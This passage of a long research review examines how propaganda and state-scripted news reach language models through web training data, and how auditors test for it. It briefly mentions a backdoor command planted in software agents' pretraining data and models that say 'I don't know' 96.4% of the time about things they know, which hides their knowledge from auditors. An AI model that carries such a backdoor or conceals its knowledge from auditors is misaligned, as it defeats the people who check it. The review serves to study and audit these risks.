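| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing |
| Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | Nothing |
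| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, plus some companies' phone numbers |

The Glassbridge sites distribute Chinese state media under other names. Their pages load the article text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the JavaScript, so the copies DFRLab checked did not contain the article text.

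Press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, and Llama almost exactly reproduced one from 2023 about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War. PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends press releases to many outlets, also carried it, so Llama didn't necessarily learn it from Glassbridge.

### What a memorisation test can prove

A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that a model trained on the text or a copy of it. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could still guess each token correctly 90% of the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 200 tokens in a row right would be

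0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007,

or less than one in a billion. A company's phone number is much shorter but also very hard to guess. Formulaic text is weaker evidence, because a model may complete an official title or a stock phrase without having seen that particular page. As *Hubble* points out, it is difficult to tell from an existing model whether it memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it appeared often.

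A tester can check whether the text was merely predictable by seeing if the model completes similar articles published after its release just as well. DFRLab does not report such a comparison, although Llama's failure to reproduce the Doppelgänger articles suggests that it could not complete Russian propaganda by guessing alone.

The result also doesn't show which website supplied the text, because other sites copy RT's articles. It doesn't show that Llama treats the claim about the laboratories as true, either. A model can memorise a false article and its rebuttal equally well, and DFRLab did not measure whether the article had changed Llama's answers to questions about Ukraine.

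Negative results are harder to interpret. Repetition makes exact memorisation more likely, and Common Crawl had at least 17 copies of the RT article but perhaps only one or two of each Doppelgänger page. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or Llama may have trained on them without memorising the wording. The false vaccine articles changed a model's answers even though it had apparently processed each only once, and a memorisation test might well have missed them.

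DFRLab therefore goes too far when it says that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". A better test would include ordinary news articles with as many archived copies as the Doppelgänger pages. If Llama could reproduce the ordinary articles but none of the Doppelgänger ones, filtering would be the more likely explanation. Even then, Llama could have been trained on the same claims in different wording, a particular concern with the Pravda network because of its many translations.

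### From a false article to a test

The RT article illustrates how long detection can take. Meta gives December 2023 as the cut-off for all its Llama 3.1 models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested two smaller versions with questions about news events with known dates, and found that the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge dropped off in September 2023.

| Date | What happened |
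|---|---|
| January 2023 | RT published the article |
| During 2023 | Common Crawl saved at least 17 copies |
| September 2023 | Measured end of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge |
| December 2023 | Meta's stated cut-off for Llama 3.1 |
| July 2024 | Meta released Llama 3.1 |
| April 2026 | DFRLab published its test |

People outside Meta could first test Llama 3.1 for the article 18 months after RT published it. DFRLab's result came 21 months later, so more than half of the delay was because nobody had looked, or at least nobody had published what they found.

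The wait can be longer for a claim that just misses a cut-off. Anthropic's technical details page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a cut-off of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. A tester who examined the new model in June would find no sign of a claim planted in February. Anthropic lists June 2026 cut-offs for its current models. If those dates are right, no test of a public Claude model in early December 2026 could detect a claim first planted after June.

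The cut-off may no longer be the main obstacle for the Pravda pages. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the financial knowledge of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, extended into 2026. Common Crawl had saved the 40,000 pages by November 2025, so either model could have trained on some of them. Li and colleagues tested the assistant versions of these models, on which memorisation tests are less reliable. But anyone can download the parameters and compare the probability the model assigns to a Pravda article with the probability it assigns to similar text from other sites.

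Corrections can also be published too late to be included in a model's pretraining data. If a newspaper had disproved RT's story in 2024, the article would have come too late for Llama 3.1. Pęzik and colleagues give an example from workplace safety. In February 2024, the EU set a limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of workers' blood. When asked whether that level in factory workers required action, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave an answer based on older, less protective American standards, with no indication of uncertainty. This error did not come from planted data, but a planted claim could persist in the same way after it had been publicly disproved.

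Even a correction published before the cut-off may not change a model's usual answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. Models that could give the new answer usually gave the old one unless the question mentioned the reform. For one group of merged units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. The paper suggests that older text about the former units may outweigh the new, although it did not examine the training data. An auditor who asks only about the correction could conclude that a model is up to date, while users who ask ordinary questions still get the old answer.

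### Search and refusals can hide what a model learned

Live search can introduce falsehoods into a model's answers, but it can also stop an auditor from detecting ones the model has already learned. If a model had learned RT's story about the laboratories, it might find a fact-check through search and answer correctly. An app built on the same model without search could still repeat the story. Search does not reliably protect users either. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may fail to identify when a question needs recent information, or may retrieve incomplete results.

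Even with search switched off, an auditor can miss what a model has learned, because post-training often teaches models to decline questions about recent events. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time. An auditor who allowed that answer would have seen very little of what the model had learned, and could miss a planted claim in the same way. But forcing an answer makes some models guess, so the auditor needs to compare the results with those of a model that could not have seen the claim.

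### Stated and real cut-offs

A single cut-off date can't describe all of a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, the most direct study of this problem, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version, which is a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia, because the model's knowledge matched that version best.

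Some models matched their stated dates. Pythia's training data included three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and its effective cut-off was the same month. But RedPajama best matched the versions from mid-2019, even though its developers had included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. When Cheng and colleagues searched its training data, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text was from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, where a new crawl can contain many old copies of a page. Deduplication software had missed copies with small differences, sometimes only in spacing.

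A correction on Wikipedia could therefore appear in the newest snapshot while older copies of the error still outnumber it. Excluded material can also enter the training data through copies on other sites. The RefinedWeb corpus leaves out Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective Wikipedia cut-off of around January 2020.

A model can also be more up to date on some facts than on others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small Olmo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly, with three wordings of each question. Some answers were current to about 2023, while others were out of date.

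Newer studies estimate cut-offs from answers, so they can include models whose parameters are secret. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Stated cut-off | Measured cut-off | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for all training data | February 2025 | October 2025 |
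| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some fields | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |

The Llama figure comes from Pęzik and colleagues, who looked for sudden drops in the quality of answers to 1,713 questions about the news. The rest come from Li and colleagues, who used 9,000 financial questions and defined the cut-off as the first month in which accuracy had fallen to its later, lower level. By that definition, a model whose training data ended in May would have a cut-off of June. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company's crawling ran until about May 2026, which fits the measurement. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because the model's accuracy fell gradually from late 2025. When Li and colleagues repeated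 the analysis on random resamples of the questions, only a third of the resamples gave a cut-off of June.

A model's cut-off also varies by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5's measured cut-off was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of the US market ended in March, three months before its knowledge of the Chinese market. The questions about the two markets were in different languages, so the researchers could not tell whether the language or the country caused the gap.

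Pęzik and colleagues found two drops in many models and suggested that these might correspond to different stages of training. In Claude Sonnet 4, the first came in February 2023 and the second in December 2024. But at least 11 models from nine developers had a drop in the second half of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers changed their training data at the same point. The questions may become harder there, in which case the later drops are better evidence of a cut-off. Li and colleagues checked for this problem by giving their questions to older models, whose accuracy fell much less over the same months.

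An auditor who trusts a model's stated cut-off can misjudge where a false answer came from. If GPT-6 Astra repeated a falsehood from May 2026, its stated cut-off would seem to rule out training as the source, although the company was still crawling that month. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the latest possible cut-off. This rule is safest for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy does not change.

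### What developers could release

Several of these obstacles exist only because developers keep their base models and training data private.

| Obstacle | With a public base model | With a dated list of crawls and sites | With a searchable corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test a model before it exists | Remains | Outsiders could check the sources earlier, if the list came out before training | Outsiders could check the text earlier, if the corpus came out before training |
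| The model never saw a correction | Remains | Testers could see which crawls came too early | Testers could see whether the correction is there |
| Search or refusals hide what the model learned | Mostly disappears | Remains | Testers could find the text but not its effect |
| The stated cut-off is wrong | Testers could measure it more easily | Mostly disappears | Disappears |

EU law comes closest to requiring a dated list. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the developer's crawlers and give the period in which they collected data. Under the official template, developers also list the top 10% of the domain names from which they collected text, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders, but the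 same information would help someone looking for propaganda.

The summaries leave out most of what an auditor would need. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and within a week the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39. The lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers named datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, and that none listed the specific websites it had crawled. The lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 apparently missing.

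OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is typical. OpenAI confirms that it trained the model on text from Common Crawl but does not name the crawls. It lists broad categories, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals", instead of domain names, so an outsider can't tell whether the training data included Pravda pages. The dates are more useful, since OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, more than three months after the model's stated cut-off.

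Some smaller developers already publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data behind its Olmo models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) released a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, the exact training mixture, and saved copies of two 7-billion-parameter models. *Common Corpus* (2025) is another public collection. Testers can search corpora like these for a planted article, so they can find out whether it was in the training data even when a memorisation test fails. Cheng and colleagues could explain why RedPajama's knowledge of Wikipedia was out of date only because they could search its training text.

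Researchers can learn little from these corpora about the data behind the most widely used chatbots, because the developers of those chatbots have their own crawlers and filters. But Common Crawl is public, and anyone can search it without waiting for a model trained on it. DFRLab recommends auditing such archives before training, when a developer can still leave a page out of the training data.

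## State media, post-training and national bias

Web archives such as Common Crawl contain a lot of government-written news, probably meant for human readers. Two studies from May 2026 give different explanations of why chatbots favour some countries over others. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that governments that control the press already affect chatbots' answers through the training data. Bladon and Bent, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that national bias arises in post-training. The two teams measured different things, and most of their results are compatible.

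### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, most of them about China. They looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. One collection of this text held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

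The first study compared these collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. The researchers scored the overlap in five-word sequences from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical) and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that in 86% of them, one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a common source. The other thought this was true of 95%.

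About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for one keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Most of the matching documents shared passages or stock official phrases with the state's text rather than reprinting it. Only about 12% came from a known Chinese government or news site, and the sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who excluded every government domain would therefore keep most of this material.

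The paper also reports that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That figure counts state material by matching text but Wikipedia by web address, so it misses Wikipedia text copied onto other sites. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

The second study tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the models reproduced the rest almost exactly. The rates ran from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

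The researchers checked whether the models could have guessed the endings by looking at how each opening continued elsewhere in CulturaX. The opening had only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess. The result is good evidence that the models trained on the language of Chinese state media. It does not show how much of it they saw or which websites supplied it, because the researchers chose phrases that many documents repeat.

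### What scripted news did to Llama 2

Only the third of the six studies changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages with the state-coordinated text removed. They saved a copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions.

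They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it chose the newly trained model's answer almost 80% of the time. The team's page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, explains that 50% would mean no difference. An answer could be chosen without praising the government, and a slightly warmer answer counted as much as a complete reversal.

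Some answers did reverse. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it answered no and called China a democracy. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on general web pages still answered yes.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect. Every copy went through the same fine-tuning, so any differences between them that aren't due to chance must come from the added pretraining. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share many tokens with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. The researchers found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

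Ordinary pretraining would probably produce a weaker effect. The 6,400 examples contained at most about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 2 trillion in Llama 2's original training, but they were the only text the model saw just before fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that later training tends to have more influence. The effect of the scripted news also shrank when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers fine-tune on many languages, which may weaken the effect in the same way.

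### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media influences a model mainly through Chinese text, the model's answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese question and one to its English equivalent. They saw both answers in the same language so that they couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to its subject 75.3% of the time when the subject was Chinese and 52.8% when it wasn't.

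The same tendency appeared when AI models judged the answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results. The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations in their dataset began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of those prompts were requests to write something, often a school essay or a work document, so the model's slant could end up in text that other people read.

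For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour the government. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the local one.

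The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English, so a peculiarity of English probably doesn't explain it. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They may have less political writing online, or more people who avoid criticising officials for fear of punishment. Such self-censorship would still be an effect of state power, though not of scripted news.

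The paper's audits used models that were old by the time it appeared. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a repeat of the sixth study on newer models, which found the same relationship with press freedom in GPT-5.5. The repeat also showed that the language audits can miss a heavy slant, because they measure only how much a model's slant changes with the language. The team's *Cross-Model Audit* points out that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, favours China in both Chinese and English, so its answers in the two languages differ little in slant.

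### Making a model choose between two countries

Bladon and Bent compared seven open-weight base models with the chat models their developers had made from them through post-training. The models had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Three of the developers were Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

Their forced-choice probe describes a dispute between two countries and asks which one, A or B, behaved more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two countries disagree about whether the intrusion was an accident. The researchers inserted 28 pairs of countries into each scenario. They read the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, so it didn't need to write anything.

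A model may be biased towards the answer labelled A or the country mentioned first. To cancel this out, the researchers swapped the countries and averaged the results. They also asked which country had behaved less justifiably. A model biased towards China should choose China when asked which country behaved more justifiably, and its opponent when asked which behaved less justifiably. The main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios that produced this reversal in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

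The researchers expressed each preference as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country).

Log-odds of zero mean the model is evenly split, positive log-odds mean it favours China, and negative log-odds mean it favours the opponent. Raising e to the power of the log-odds gives the ordinary odds.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the clearest result. The chat model scored +2.91, and

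e^2.91 ≈ 18,

so it favoured China by about 18 to 1. The base model scored −0.15, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which the researchers could not distinguish from an even split. The change between the two is 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06, and

e^3.06 ≈ 21.

Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds after post-training. The 95% confidence interval for those odds is between about 8 to 1 and 43 to 1.

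Qwen's preference does not seem to depend on facts about China. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, the chat model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

Users would probably see a much weaker bias than 18 to 1. When the researchers let the chat model explain itself briefly before answering, its score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its actual choices were split almost evenly between China and its opponents, because it tended to pick option B regardless of which country that was. Telling the model to be neutral also reduced the bias substantially but did not eliminate it.

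### How strong is the pattern across developers?

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. Those six scored between −0.73 and −0.15, so all leaned slightly against China, and the lowest score means odds of about 2 to 1. The seventh, Zhipu's GLM 4, scored −1.47. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained this "base" model on instructions, and they leave it out of the claim. The score for Mistral's base model is also doubtful, because the model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%. That leaves five base models with reliable scores near zero.

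The chat models differed much more. All three Western ones moved against China. The results for the Chinese ones were mixed.

| Chinese developer and model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Still, six of the seven models moved in the direction that the researchers associated with their developer's country or region. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be

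2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125.

Six of the seven models changed in the same direction. If either direction were equally likely for each model, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). This calculation includes the seven ways one model could be the exception and the one way all could agree, doubled to cover the opposite direction. The count is therefore weak evidence of a general rule. A second test, which accounts for the size of each change, gave p = 0.032. Both tests include GLM, whose starting point the researchers distrust. Without it, the count is five out of six and the first p-value rises to about 0.22.

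The definition of the expected direction is also loose. The researchers counted the model from Mistral, a French company, as fitting the pattern because it moved against China. But in English, its chat model also scored −1.46 on France. It favoured France only when the scenario was in French, by a modest +0.45.

There is much stronger evidence that post-training changes national preferences than that it changes them in the developer's favour. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that Chinese-made models refused political questions far more often than models from elsewhere. This difference between developers probably also arises in post-training, because that is when models generally learn to refuse.

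### Do the two studies conflict?

The two teams tested different models on different questions and made different comparisons, so both explanations could be right, even though the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* suggests that one must be wrong.

| | Waight and colleagues | Bladon and Bent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Commercial GPT and Claude models, plus Llama models for the training experiment | Seven pairs of small open-weight models |
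| Questions | Opinions of real leaders, institutions and political systems | Invented disputes between two countries |
| Languages | Each country's language against English | Mainly English, with French and Chinese versions |
| Main comparison | One finished model in two languages, or one model after different added pretraining | A base model and the chat model made from it |

A model can learn to describe the Chinese Communist Party as democratic without learning to take China's side in a dispute over an aircraft. Bladon and Bent also used scenarios that would make sense for any pair of countries, which ruled out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen. Chinese state media's coverage is most distinctive on subjects like these, so a preference learned from it might not appear in their test.

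The two studies' central results are compatible. The Llama 2 results show that pretraining text can change a model's answers about China, even when every copy receives the same post-training, but they don't measure how much of a commercial model's slant comes from that text. The Qwen results show that a large preference can appear between the base model and the chat model, without identifying the cause. Alibaba may have included text that favours China in the post-training data.

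Bladon and Bent's results also give some support to the other side. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English. Without GLM and Mistral, the increase averaged 0.17, which raises the odds by about a fifth. The remaining five models would all move the same way by chance about 6% of the time. Post-training did not measurably widen this gap between languages (p = 0.66), so a difference like the one Waight and colleagues found in commercial models may already exist, in a weaker form, before post-training. But the translations could also explain the gap, because an AI model translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style alone might make China look better.

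### Preferences that a base model does not show

Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that the forced-choice probe does not detect. A base model may not connect a multiple-choice question with what it learned from millions of news articles. Post-training could teach it to make that connection, which would make an existing preference look new.

Similarly, in the experiments that planted a command in software agents, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much stronger. An auditor who compared the models before and after fine-tuning would have blamed the fine-tuning for most of the effect, although the poison was in the pretraining data.

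Qwen is harder to explain this way. Its base model gave 99.8% of its probability to the two letters, so it was clearly following the question's format, yet it still showed no preference. Post-training is therefore the more likely origin of at least part of Qwen's bias. This is not certain, because a model can follow a question's format without drawing on everything relevant it has learned.

Research on domestic politics has run into the same difficulty. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places three base models near the centre of American politics and their post-trained versions close to strong Democrats. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and Olmo base models did not answer "yes" or "no" when asked directly. When the prompt included examples of answered questions, the researchers could measure the base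 models' bias, and they found that post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, came closer to tracing a bias through training. They used Olmo 3, whose developers have published its data and copies of the model from several stages of training. For eight areas of policy, such as migration and the environment, they compared how often the documents supported a position with how often the model did. The base model already leaned the same way as the final version on each policy, and its positions correlated with those in its main pretraining data (r = 0.92). Post-training mostly made the positions stronger. A smaller share of the post-training data was political, but that share was more one-sided. In the fine-tuning set, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning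 ones by about 6 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data.

This suggests that pretraining can set the direction of a bias and post-training its strength. But the correlation is less informative than it looks, because it rests on only eight points and the pretraining corpora were so similar that Olmo 3's positions would probably also correlate with data it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues tested only English and did not change the data to see whether the model would change too.

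### An experiment that could decide

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the post-training independently. They could build two corpora, each with plenty of Chinese and English. One would include state-coordinated documents at their natural rate. The other would replace them with independent Chinese reporting on the same people and events, so that models trained on either corpus would learn about the same amount about China's government. The researchers would then train several models from scratch on each corpus, using a different random seed for each.

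Each base model would then go through two kinds of post-training. One would use only non-political tasks, to teach the model to answer questions without giving it opinions about countries. The other would imitate a developer's full process, including its rules for political topics. That produces four types of finished model. If S is a model's score for favouring China, then

effect of state media = S(with state media) − S(without),

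measured separately under each kind of post-training. Likewise,

effect of the developer's post-training = S(full process) − S(non-political tasks only),

measured separately for each corpus.

If Waight and colleagues are right about the cause, removing state media should lower the score under both kinds of post-training, most of all in Chinese. If national bias comes entirely from post-training, removing state media should make no difference. If state media has a much larger effect under the full post-training process, that would mean post-training amplifies what the model learned earlier.

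The researchers would need to ask every model both teams' questions in both languages. They should also test the base models with a few non-political questions and their answers in the prompt, to reduce the risk of missing a preference. Bladon and Bent recommend examining copies saved at successive stages of training, such as those Olmo's developers provide. These would show when a bias appears, but researchers would have to change the training data to find out which text caused it.

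Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch. A smaller experiment is feasible, since researchers studying command-line agents trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. The results might not hold for the largest commercial models, but the developers of those models could run a better test with their own data.

### Similar to poisoning, but without an attacker

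An institution produces a large amount of consistent text, developers collect it, and the model repeats its claims without naming the source. Waight and colleagues call this mechanism "conceptually similar to training data poisoning" but add that it does not require intent. Data poisoning is deliberate, while they believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

The scripted Chinese newspaper articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so China's government had reasons to script newspapers long before anybody could have hoped to influence a popular chatbot. State outlets also tend to publish their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data. Both practices increase the state's share of what a crawler can collect, even if no government intends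 this.

Censorship has a similar effect but adds no text for an auditor to find. Suppose 100 web passages praise a policy and 100 criticise it. If censors delete 75 of the critical passages before a crawler collects them, the share that praises the policy rises from 50% to 80%.

Institutions that don't intend to mislead can influence models in the same way. Waight and colleagues also tested questions about national vaccination schedules, and the results suggested that public health information affects models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. Few people would object to a chatbot that gives parents Estonia's schedule when they ask in Estonian.

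Attribution is hard because deliberate and accidental influence look the same. Suppose the operator of the Veldon Dam sends every local website a cheerful article about the dam's safety. It may want to reassure the neighbours, or it may want chatbots to repeat the article. The text in the training data is the same in both cases, and so is its effect on the model. As Graf and colleagues showed, someone acting deliberately could also use other people's web pages, where most of the Chinese state's phrases turned up.

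Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the corpus and the model, such as from leaked plans or public statements like those linking Russian propagandists to chatbots. Timing will also become less useful as evidence of intent because, now that researchers have shown the effect, a government could keep publishing exactly as before but with the aim of influencing chatbots.

The same uncertainty applies to post-training. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or whether the preference was a side effect of training for something else, such as avoiding offensive answers. Alibaba's instructions to the people who wrote and ranked its training examples might show which is true, but outsiders cannot see them.

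## Testing models for regional and ideological bias

An auditor can measure a model's political slant without knowing whether state media, post-training or an attacker caused it. Waight and colleagues compared answers in two languages, and Bladon and Bent compared base models with chat models. Other researchers have scored answers against lists of propaganda claims, asked models to rate world leaders, hidden a political choice in a request about cooking, and compared the internals of two models. Each method depends on some idea of how an unbiased model would behave.

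### Scoring answers against known narratives

The simplest tests need only a model's answers. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran one on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The test consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as four American models.

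The underlying rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so filters in the company's app can't explain the difference.

The gap is less certain in English than in Chinese. If each of the 190 questions counted once, 5% would be nine or ten answers and 2.5% about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 12% in Chinese would be about 23 answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. CAISI may have checked each answer for several narratives, which would make both estimates more precise.

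NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since it tested DeepSeek V3.1, so these figures don't show that Kimi was worse than that model. On the expanded set, an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

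NIST describes a high score as censorship, but repeating a talking point is different from refusing to answer. A model that refused every question could appear to have no slant, depending on how the graders treat refusals, so an auditor should report refusals separately.

CAISI's later evaluations don't always include this test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers capabilities and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but neither gives a score for political narratives.

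NewsGuard has tested Chinese chatbots more recently and reports much higher failure rates. In August 2026, seven of them failed to debunk ten pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). A year earlier, five chatbots had failed to give accurate information 60% of the time, as Lin and Sadeghi (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*. NewsGuard tested a different number of chatbots each time, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the chatbots improved. Its rates are higher than CAISI's partly because it counts avoiding the question as a failure, even if the chatbot doesn't repeat the false claim.

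Tests that ask only about China can also miss effects on other subjects. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, political opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. The models did this regardless of the political system of the country in question or its relations with China.

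### Asking for both sides

Developers also test their own models for even-handedness on domestic politics, often by making the same request from opposite sides. For example, a tester might ask for one persuasive essay in favour of removing the Veldon Dam and another in favour of keeping it. The tester or a second model then checks whether the essays are equally thorough and whether the model added warnings to only one.

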